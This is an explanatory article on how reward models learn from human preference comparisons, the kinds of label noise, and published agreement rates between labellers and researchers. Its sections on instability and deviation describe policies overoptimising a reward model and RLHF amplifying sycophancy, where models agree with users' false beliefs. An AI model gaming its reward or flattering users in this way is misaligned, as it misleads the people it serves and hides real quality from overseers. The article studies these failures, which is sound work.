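# Noise in human preference labels and its effect on reward models

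## How does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from these records to give any answer a single score. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. They use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity, tact or the right degree of caution.

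Human preference labels are not consistent. In a 2020 OpenAI project, two people judging the same pair of answers chose the same one 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Research papers often state that OpenAI and Anthropic report enough label noise to make reward models unstable and move them away from human values. That statement combines several claims and uses both "noise" and "unstable" in more than one sense. Separating these claims and meanings requires knowing how reward models are trained.

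### From comparisons to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work with modern neural networks, though on Atari games and simulated robots rather than text. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and picked the better clip. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method at OpenAI to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They began with a language model already trained to summarise from human-written examples, then followed three steps.

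The researchers asked labellers (the people who give the judgements, whether crowdworkers, contractors or researchers) to read a post and two summaries and choose the better one. Each choice is a preference label. The team released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons and paid for only one label for most of them, to cover as many pairs as possible. OpenAI's researchers later gathered labels more cheaply for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

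They then trained a reward model, which is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for a whole answer instead of a prediction of the next word.

Last, they trained the policy, which is the researchers' name for the language model under training. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

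training reward = score − β × log(policy's probability of the answer ÷ starting model's probability of it)

The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have written. The team's main runs used a β of 0.05, so an answer that had become ten times as likely lost about 0.12 points. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores deserve some trust.

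When ChatGPT appeared, RLHF made up most of a language model's training after pretraining. It is now one of several stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Of these three stages, only RLHF depends on a proxy for what people want.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

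A preference label records which answer won and gives no score for the reward model to copy. The bridge from wins to scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward model's score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A's score rises further above B's. Christiano and colleagues compared the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, so a raw score means little on its own.

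Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does so by minimising a loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −log P(the labeller's choice)

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1.0. Sigmoid(1.0) is 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeller will choose A 73% of the time. If the label is A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the label is B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. In either case, training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The change is larger when the label was less expected, so a wrong label on a clear pair has an outsized effect. The chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score is called the margin, which here is 1.0 if the label is A and −1.0 if it is B.

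The formula predicted 73% rather than 100%, so it allows for inconsistent choices from the start. In Lambert's words, it treats observed preferences as "a noisy reflection" of underlying strengths. If 100 labellers judge this pair and 73 choose A, equal scores give an average loss of 0.69 over the 100 labels. A lead of 1.0 for A lowers the average to 0.58. A lead of 3.0, or 95% confidence in A, raises it to 0.86, because each of the 27 dissenting labels now adds a loss of 3.05. The loss is lowest where the predicted share matches the real one, so the dissenting labels determine the distance between the two scores. If all 100 labellers had chosen A, the loss would have kept falling as the lead widened, and the labels would have set no limit on the lead. When each pair has only one label, the network has to learn these shares from many similar pairs.

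The formula assumes that each answer has one score, the same for every labeller, and that errors become rarer as the gap between two answers' scores grows. At a gap of 5, fewer than one label in a hundred should favour the worse answer. Researchers can use the formula without believing that people judge this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, presents the formula as a local approximation that makes the statistics tractable, rather than as a claim that human values are single numbers.

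### What people call noise

Four different things go by the name of label noise, and they fit the formula to different degrees.

Labellers sometimes slip, for example by misreading the prompt or clicking on the wrong side at the end of a long shift. These slips count as random noise because they fall in either direction without a pattern. The formula requires errors to become rare on easy pairs, but slips do not. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in 2017 by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. They did not measure the 10% figure, and the standard loss for language models does not include this correction.

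Asking labellers to check their own work may not catch many mistakes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare AI answers and then explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants let 91% of the 200 swaps pass, and some praised the rejected answer for qualities that their chosen answer lacked. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, so the experiment tests memory of a choice more than the quality of the choice, but labellers who can't tell that a label has been reversed are poorly placed to check it.

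Labellers may also guess when two responses are nearly tied, and the Bradley-Terry model describes this kind of inconsistency well. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from OpenAI's summarisation data. Two summaries of a post about a road trip split 22 labellers evenly, while all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. A single label on the road-trip pair is therefore as likely to favour one summary as the other, but the recorded label may not show this. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie and stored it as half a vote for each side. Anthropic's early labellers used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, and the company reduced their answers to a win or loss for training, as Lambert recounts in *Preference Data*. A win-or-loss label looks the same whether labellers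 would split evenly or agree unanimously.

When two answers are nearly tied, labellers' guesses are random only if nothing biases them towards one answer. Wu cites an old experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason. Labellers who see no real difference between two answers might similarly favour the longer one, or the one on the right.

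Some disagreements reflect real differences of values. One prompt in a public dataset asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One answer says there are none, and the other offers some. Two careful labellers can choose differently here, and each would make the same choice again. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this dataset and another, and concluded that most disagreements came from individual taste or ambiguous prompts, not from mistakes. Each person's labels follow a pattern, so they are not random noise, and calling them errors assumes that one side is right. They do, however, contradict the formula's assumption that one score will do for everybody. With one label per pair, a reward model cannot tell a clash of values from random noise, so the result depends on who happened to be in the pool. If the pool leans one way and the people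 the developer means to serve lean another, the error is systematic.

The last kind of error comes from a bias that many labellers share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but false ones. Lambert adds preferences for flattery and certain formatting. These errors are systematic because they push labels in the same direction across many comparisons. They can still satisfy the Bradley-Terry formula, and a reward model can fit them very well.

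Random and systematic errors have different effects as the number of labels grows. In the earlier pair, where A leads by 1.0, if labellers answer at random 10% of the time, the share choosing A falls from 73% to 71%. A reward model fitted to very many of these labels still puts A ahead, by 0.89. If instead B is longer, and every labeller values the extra length at 1.5 points, the share choosing A drops to 38%. More labels then make the reward model more likely to rank B first, even though A is better.

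Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point in general terms, that errors that are independent and centred on a stable preference tend to average out, while errors that lean one way remain, even if the labellers never influence one another. They hypothesise that the strain of working on distressing material causes such one-sided errors, but have not yet tested this on preference labels. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises the common practice of representing all human inconsistency with one constant. A constant can express how erratic labellers are, but not that they err in one direction on some pairs and not on others.

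### Instability and deviation

The word "unstable" is used just as loosely. Sometimes it describes reward model training in which the loss diverges or accuracy on held-out comparisons starts to fall. OpenAI's researchers had both problems with InstructGPT. They used reward models of 6 billion parameters partly because training at 175 billion ["could be unstable"](). They also found that a single pass through the shuffled comparisons made the reward model overfit, meaning that it memorised its training data and did worse on new cases. They attributed this to the strong correlation among comparisons from the same ranking, and fixed it by processing each ranking as one unit.

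In other papers, "instability" means that repeated runs produce different results, even if each run goes smoothly. A random seed is the number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the data and the initial weights of the new final layer. Stiennon and colleagues found that both affected their results, so they trained each reward model with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data.

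The third use concerns what happens after the reward model is finished. The same team trained a series of policies against one fixed reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while the labellers' actual preference fell, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Although the reward model does not change, its scores stop tracking quality because the policy moves towards kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the comparisons.

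A reward model can have none of these faults and still reward the wrong thing. In this case, called deviation, the fitting goes smoothly, different seeds give similar scores, and the scores continue to predict labellers' choices, but those choices don't match what the developer meant to reward. For example, if labellers reliably prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to reward agreement. The usual check, accuracy on validation labels, will not reveal the problem because those labels come from the same people and have the same bias.

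Deviation and overoptimisation can both produce a policy that scores well and answers badly, but they differ in when the damage begins. Overoptimisation begins late in training, and a stronger penalty or stopping earlier holds it off. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that if answers agreeing with users' false beliefs receive a higher average score than answers correcting them, even slight optimisation for that score makes the policy agree more often.

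## What have AI developers reported about agreement between labellers?

In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wrote that several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, "report significant noise in the human preference datasets". The researchers, who work at Fudan University and the Chinese AI company Baichuan, attributed the noise to the complexity and subjectivity of the labelling task. They said it leads to unstable reward model training and deviation from human values.

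In the paper's introduction, Wang and colleagues put the agreement rate among crowdworkers at "only about 60% to 70%", citing OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries and a 2022 paper from Anthropic. They cited the OpenAI work again for the deviation from human values. They cited neither company for the instability and relied on their own experiments.

An agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. It depends partly on how careful they are, but it also rises when there are fewer answers to choose from, when the answers differ more in quality, and when researchers leave out ties. Labellers can agree with one another and still disagree with the researchers who hired them. To interpret a rate, readers therefore need to know who the labellers were, what they compared, and whose choices theirs were checked against.

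### OpenAI's work on summaries

The oldest figures come from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used RLHF at OpenAI to train GPT-2, a small language model by later standards, to continue passages of fiction in a chosen style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers from the company Scale AI picked the best of four texts at a time, so two people picking at random would agree 25% of the time.

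The team sent one query in twenty to five labellers instead of one. After data collection, two authors answered a sample of 100 of these queries. They did this for two tasks, choosing the happiest continuation of a story and choosing the best summary of a Reddit post.

The authors agreed with each other 62% of the time on sentiment and 61% on summaries, plus or minus five points. The figures for the hired labellers are less certain because the paper's main text and appendix conflict. According to the main text, authors and labellers agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. In the appendix, those are the rates at which labellers agreed with one another, while authors and labellers agreed 44% of the time on sentiment and 38% on summaries. In both versions, the authors agreed with each other much more than with the labellers. Everyone answered the same kind of query, so difficulty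 alone cannot explain the gap.

The difficulty of the queries helps explain why even the authors disagreed on nearly four in ten. They wrote that the queries had no clear right answer, especially when the texts were similar, as texts from a single model often are. A labeller might have to choose between an inaccurate summary and an incomplete one, which the authors said they struggled to do consistently.

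The team collected labels while the policy was still training, so Scale had to return them quickly. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

The summarising policy then learned to copy whole sentences from Reddit posts, which it did 71% of the time. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of posts. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. They concluded that the labellers had not been evaluating the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn, and they named data quality as the limiting factor in their experiments. The labels trained the model to do something its designers did not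 want, but because labellers shared the preference for copied sentences, the error was systematic rather than random noise.

Stiennon and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, reorganised the labelling in 2020. They sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches, which left time for checks. Labellers received detailed instructions, regular feedback, a shared chat room and office hours with the researchers. Each labeller answered some questions from a common pool so the researchers could compare labellers, and they dismissed the lowest performers.

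These labellers chose between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%. The researchers mostly labelled summaries from one model with 1.3 billion parameters. On those pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Hired labellers now matched researchers about as often as researchers matched each other, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true rates could be equal.

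The raw percentages from 2019 and 2020 are not comparable, because people agree by luck more often when they have two options than when they have four. A rough correction measures how far a rate lies along the way from chance to perfect agreement:

corrected agreement = (agreement rate − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate)

On summaries, the authors' 61% agreement in 2019 becomes 48%, and the researchers' 73% in 2020 becomes 46%, so these experts were about as consistent in both years. Agreement between hired labellers and researchers rose from 28% (or 17%, if the 2019 appendix is right) to 54%. Since the experts found the task no easier, better instructions and closer supervision probably account for much of the improvement.

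The 77% is higher than the rate for the reward model's training data, where the team estimated that labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other (72%). The type of pair made a large difference. When both summaries came from the same trained policy, the least proficient labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time. When one summary came from a model and the other from the Reddit user who wrote the post, the most proficient labellers reached about 85%. All these rates exclude comparisons on which either person had no preference, and counting those as disagreements would lower them.

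Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% to 80%, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. The 95% is not comparable with the other figures, because people who confer are not judging independently. It does suggest that the researchers could settle most of their disagreements by talking, which would be surprising if the disagreements came mainly from fixed differences in taste.

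Stiennon and colleagues believed that "substantial noise" came from difficult and subjective comparisons. They still judged the labels to be of fairly high quality, because the reward model did worse when they left out low-confidence labels and did not improve when they left out the labellers with poorer agreement.

### InstructGPT's contractors and Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. They judged responses to a wide range of prompts, including requests for stories, advice, translations and factual answers, and some prompts touched on controversial subjects. OpenAI's researchers called the agreement "quite high" for so complex a task, and noted that researchers had agreed at about the same rate on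 summaries in 2020.

OpenAI chose these labellers, about 40 contractors, partly for their agreement with its own staff. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

A second group of labellers took no screening test and produced no training data, yet its members agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time. The gap is larger than the margins of error. The screening test measured agreement with researchers, whereas the 77.3% measures agreement among labellers, so the gap does not show that screening was useless. The second group may also have judged pairs that were easier to tell apart, because it evaluated finished models.

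The researchers also tested whether a reward model trained on some labellers could predict the choices of others. They split the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on, so most of what they learned carried over to other contractors. However, the researchers wrote that the method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with human values more broadly.

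*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a lighter selection process at Anthropic. The researchers recruited experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers talked with a chat model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers reviewed only the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data. They looked at how sophisticated and varied these workers' conversations were, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. They hired others through the freelancing site Upwork after similar checks, and banned a few workers whose data was very poor. They did not filter workers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

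Anthropic also gave its workers less guidance than OpenAI gave its own, largely leaving the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to their intuition. In some conversations the workers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value for money as a smaller one with stricter checks.

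Bai and colleagues measured agreement only afterwards. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 examples from the test data, which the team called poor compared with OpenAI's two most recent projects at the time. After correction for chance, agreement was 26%, about half of the 54% that OpenAI's labellers and researchers reached in 2020.

The 63% figure is rough, because a sample of 320 leaves a margin of error of about five points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Anthropic had left out every comparison on which the worker expressed the weakest available preference, so pairs that the workers found too close to call cannot account for the low rate.

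Some of the disagreement may have arisen because people applied different standards. OpenAI's labellers had learned the researchers' criteria, while Anthropic's had mostly used their own. A researcher and a crowdworker could both judge carefully and still differ over whether a polite refusal was helpful. Other disagreements probably arose because the crowdworkers checked too little. They often preferred replies with broken web links, and Bai and colleagues had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

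Anthropic released comparisons from this project as a public dataset, HH-RLHF. Other developers and academic researchers, including Wang and colleagues at Fudan, have since trained reward models on it, so any weakness in its labels affects their reward models too.

### Clear and close comparisons at Meta

Agreement varies widely between pairs of answers, which an average rate does not show. Meta measured this variation in 2023 while developing Llama 2, a family of openly available language models. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, in which labellers chose one of two answers and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better or unsure". Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, then tested how often each scored the labeller's choice higher on new comparisons.

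When labellers had rated one answer "significantly better", the safety model gave that answer the higher score 94.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for "negligibly better". Across the same four ratings, the helpfulness model's accuracy on its own test data was 80.7%, 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7%.

These figures show how often a reward model agreed with individual labels, not how often labellers agreed with each other. Low accuracy on close pairs could mean that the labels were nearly random, or that the reward model missed small but real differences. Meta said that similar answers are hard to judge because labellers are subjective and rely on fine details, which is consistent with both explanations. It also reported that labellers agreed with each other more on distinct pairs than on similar ones, so at least part of the difficulty came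 from the labels.

Over all pairs, the safety model's accuracy was 64.5% and the helpfulness model's was 63.2%. Both averages are close to the accuracy on slight preferences, so a large share of Meta's pairs must have contained responses of similar quality. A developer could raise such an average by collecting more one-sided pairs, without its labellers judging any better. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking companies by a single percentage, especially as Anthropic left out the weakest preferences and Meta kept them.

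Meta also measured agreement between labellers when it compared finished chat models. Three labellers judged each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. Meta reported Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, gives partial credit when two ratings are close, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The values ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and were lower when the models being compared were similar in quality.

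### How the claim differs from the reports

OpenAI and Anthropic did report substantial disagreement, but the claim is inaccurate about their figures. Anthropic's 63% is agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, not among crowdworkers. In OpenAI's 2020 training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, slightly above the range that Wang and colleagues gave. Those labellers were contractors whom the researchers had trained and monitored.

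Agreement rates depend on which people a study compares, because labellers who share a habit can agree with each other and still disagree with researchers. The appendix figures from 2019 may be an example. On Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers only 38% of the time. A shortcut shared by many labellers would explain this gap, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could be due to chance.

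The claim also omits how the developers judged their own data. Anthropic called its agreement rate poor. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers reported substantial noise but still rated their labels fairly highly, and in 2022 they were content with a similar agreement rate. A critic may reasonably think OpenAI's researchers were too generous, since at 72% agreement two labellers still differ on more than one comparison in four. The agreement rate alone does not show how many of those labels are wrong.

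Neither company attributed unstable training to disagreement between labellers. OpenAI reported instability in its 175-billion-parameter reward models, and described agreement favourably in the same paper. Anthropic reported that reward models trained only on its helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, meaning that when the scores implied crowdworkers would choose an answer 80% of the time, they chose it about 80% of the time. These models had therefore learned to predict how often crowdworkers would disagree, as the Bradley-Terry formula allows.

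The claimed deviation from human values has the weakest support. Wang and colleagues cited OpenAI's 2020 paper for it, and two findings there might fit. One is the mismatch between labellers and researchers in the 2019 project, which Stiennon and colleagues mentioned to explain why they had changed their methods. The other is overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues attributed neither to disagreement between labellers. All of these projects measured whether one person's choice matched that of another labeller or a researcher, and none measured human values.

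The abstract's words about instability and deviation may be Wang and colleagues' own conclusion, not part of what they say the companies reported. Their experiments do concern unstable training, so on this more charitable reading the sentence is merely ambiguous. But anyone who repeats it without mentioning the experiments presents an inference by researchers at Fudan and Baichuan as a finding by OpenAI and Anthropic.

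### Figures published since 2024

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that NVIDIA released in October 2024. Scale AI assigned three to five labellers to each pair of answers. The labellers chose from six options, ranging from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. They could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not declare a tie.

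The NVIDIA team reported agreement as a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighting counts opposite extremes as a much larger disagreement than neighbouring options. The raw labels scored 0.489, which the team called moderate. The team then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded pairs where those three were still far apart or where the average label showed no preference. This filtering removed roughly three pairs in ten and raised agreement to 0.878. Much of that rise comes from removing labels that disagreed, so the raw score is the better guide to how consistently people judge.

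Labellers also preferred the second answer slightly more often than the first, 41.6% of the time compared with 36.5%. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA could not tell whether this was because labellers favoured the answer they had read last or because stronger models had written more of the second answers.

The same team argued that poor data limits what a reward model can learn, and used HH-RLHF as an example. On a set of hard comparisons between chat answers, reward models trained on HH-RLHF reached no more than 60% accuracy, while a model of the same size trained on NVIDIA's earlier ratings exceeded 80%. Label noise is one possible reason, but the datasets also differ in their answers, since those in HH-RLHF came from Anthropic's models of 2022 or earlier.

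Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the ChatGLM chat service, trained reward models on 221,866 comparisons (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024, *ChatGLM-RLHF*). It filtered out ties, and also cycles, in which the labels favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cycles are evidence of inconsistency even when no two people have judged the same pair. The larger reward model agreed with carefully checked human labels 65% of the time, and the smaller one 59%. Hou and colleagues considered biased labels often unavoidable, and their main example was a preference for longer, well-structured answers. A high agreement rate would not rule out this kind of systematic error.

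The most detailed recent percentages come from data used to evaluate models rather than train them. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of how well models follow instructions, built at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, and the University of Washington. To qualify, its 16 labellers had to choose correctly on at least nine of ten easy pairs. Four people then judged each of 1,752 pairs, with the option of a tie. On average, each person's choice matched the most common choice of the other three 67.0% of the time. Two individuals would probably have agreed less often, because one person's choice varies more than the most common choice of three.

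Agreement varied by task, from 59.5% on open questions and 62.6% on brainstorming to 73.8% on extracting information from a text and 74.3% on reasoning about numerical data. Lyu and colleagues concluded that people apply different standards to open-ended answers and give different weight to content, detail and tone. The labellers had passed a test and spent about three minutes on each pair, so haste probably does not explain most of the disagreement.

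The table collects the main agreement figures. The last column applies the correction for chance where the figures allow it.

| Source | Task | People compared | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Best of four: sentiment; Reddit summaries | Two authors | 62%; 61% | 49%; 48% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | The same | Author and labeller | 38%; 46% (main text) or 44%; 38% (appendix) | 17%; 28% or 25%; 17% |
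| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Better of two summaries from one model | Labeller and researcher | 77% | 54% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | The same | Two researchers | 73% | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | All training comparisons | Two labellers | 72% | 44% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Answers to varied prompts | Two training labellers | 72.6% | 45% |
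| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | The same | Two held-out labellers | 77.3% | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Better of two chat replies | Researcher and crowdworker | About 63% | 26% |
| Meta's Llama 2 evaluations, 2023 | Seven-point rating of two answers | Three labellers | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 | Already corrected |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2024 | Better of two answers, ties allowed | One labeller and the majority of three others | 67.0% | Not comparable |
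| Wang and colleagues (NVIDIA), 2025 | Six-point preference between two answers | Three to five labellers | Weighted kappa of 0.489 before filtering | Already corrected |

The three recent publications are too few to show whether developers now disclose less about their labels than they did between 2019 and 2023. They also describe data from 2024 or earlier, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they are a poor guide to the labels used to train today's leading models. Their agreement figures compare labellers only with each other, so they could miss problems like those at OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2022, which researchers found by comparing the labellers' choices with their own.

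## How much label error does a given agreement rate imply?

In OpenAI's 2020 training data, two labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time. If one summary in each pair is better, then exactly one labeller is wrong in each of the 28% of cases where they disagree, so the wrong labels in those cases make up 14% of all labels. Two labellers can also agree on the worse summary, and the agreement rate does not show how often they do. Estimating the error rate from the agreement rate therefore requires an assumption about how labellers make mistakes, and different assumptions give very different error rates.

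### Two ways to reach 72%

Suppose that every pair has a better answer, and that each labeller picks it with probability p, independently of everyone else. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 0.72 gives p = 0.83, so about 17% of labels are wrong. Disagreements supply 14 points of that, and pairs on which both labellers slipped supply the other 3. The same equation can be written as

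(2p − 1)² = 2 × agreement − 1

With two options, the right-hand side is the agreement rate corrected for chance, which is 44% here. Because p depends on the square root of this corrected rate, labels can be more accurate than one would expect from a low value.

Suppose instead that labellers never make accidental errors, but on many pairs they can't tell which answer is better. On 44% of pairs the better answer is clear to everyone, and on the other 56% everyone guesses at random. Labellers agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the rest, so the agreement rate is again 72%. The number of wrong labels depends on whether the answers in the unclear pairs differ in quality. If they are equally good, no label is wrong. If one is better in a way that labellers can't detect, for example because the other contains a factual error outside their knowledge, half of those labels are wrong, or 28%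 of the dataset.

The difference matters when cleaning a dataset by keeping only the pairs on which two labellers agree. If labellers make mistakes independently, about 4% of the remaining labels are wrong. In the coin-flip model, labellers agree only by luck on 39% of the remaining pairs. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman warned computational linguists that high overall agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for extracting some highly reliable data. In the coin-flip model, for example, agreement is mediocre but 44% of the pairs have perfectly reliable labels. High agreement can also come from a bias that labellers share.

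### What a majority vote reveals

A result from OpenAI's 2020 project can help to choose between the models. For training comparisons that enough labellers had judged, Stiennon and colleagues compared the majority label from three people with a researcher's choice. The majority labels matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, up from 72% for single labels.

If labellers make errors independently, the majority vote of three should be right more often than a single labeller, because at least two must be wrong on the same pair for the majority to be wrong. The majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 0.92 when p is 0.83. Researchers agreed with each other about as often as labellers did, so 0.83 is a reasonable guess at their accuracy too. The majority label and the researcher then agree with probability 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17, or about 78%.

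Under the coin-flip model, a majority vote of three would leave agreement with researchers at 72%, because the majority of three coin tosses has the same odds as a single toss.

The observed 77% is much closer to the prediction for independent slips, although Stiennon and colleagues gave no margin of error for it. It is also compatible with some pairs being coin flips. If a fifth of the pairs were coin flips and labellers were right on 87% of the others, the predicted rates would be 72% and 77%, matching both observed rates. This is only an illustration, because two unknowns can usually be made to fit two numbers. The full dataset probably contained more near-ties than these rates suggest, because the team left out comparisons where either person expressed indifference.

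### Mistake or dissent?

A successful majority vote does not show that the outvoted labeller was mistaken. Suppose nobody slips, but on each pair 83% of people sincerely prefer one answer and 17% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random agree 72% of the time. A majority of three picks the more popular answer 92% of the time, and a researcher with the same spread of opinions agrees with that majority 78% of the time. Independent slips would produce the same figures, even though no label here is wrong. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an idealised setting of this kind, in which the probability attached to a pair is the preference of the whole population and each label is a random draw from it.

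The dissenters would have to be different people on different pairs. If the same 17% always held the minority view, they would rarely agree with the researchers. But even OpenAI's least proficient labellers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons.

Asking the same person twice would distinguish random errors from real disagreement. People with settled views will repeat their earlier answers, whereas people who err at random will match their own answers only as often as they match a stranger's.

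| Explanation | Two labellers agree | Majority of three matches a researcher | One labeller, asked twice, agrees | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 72% | 78% | 72% | 17% |
| Coin flips on 56% of pairs | 72% | 72% | 72% | 0% to 28% |
| Sincere dissent by 17% on each pair | 72% | 78% | 100% | 0% |
| OpenAI's 2020 result | 72% | 77% | Not reported | Unknown |

This test requires repeated judgements of the same output by the same person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most widely used preference datasets seldom include them.

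*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small, direct test of whether people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which a model had written with access to personal facts about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 59% of those they had rated "slightly better".

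These people were judging replies to their own questions, so they were the best judges of what they wanted, and differences in values between people can't explain why their choices changed. Yet they agreed with their own earlier choices no more often than OpenAI's labellers had agreed with one another. If the changes were independent slips, about 20% of their labels departed from their own settled preference. That estimate may be too high, because anyone who chose "about the same" the second time would count as inconsistent without having reversed their choice. The sample is also small, with a margin of error of at least ten points either way.

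Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran something close to a retest on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They had 33 graduate students in computer science judge 720 pairs in two ways at different times, by choosing between the answers and by rating each answer alone from 1 to 5. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched the same student's direct choice 60% of the time, while direct choices by two students matched 59% of the time. The change of task may account for some of the inconsistency, because a flaw that stands out beside a better answer can be easy to miss in isolation.

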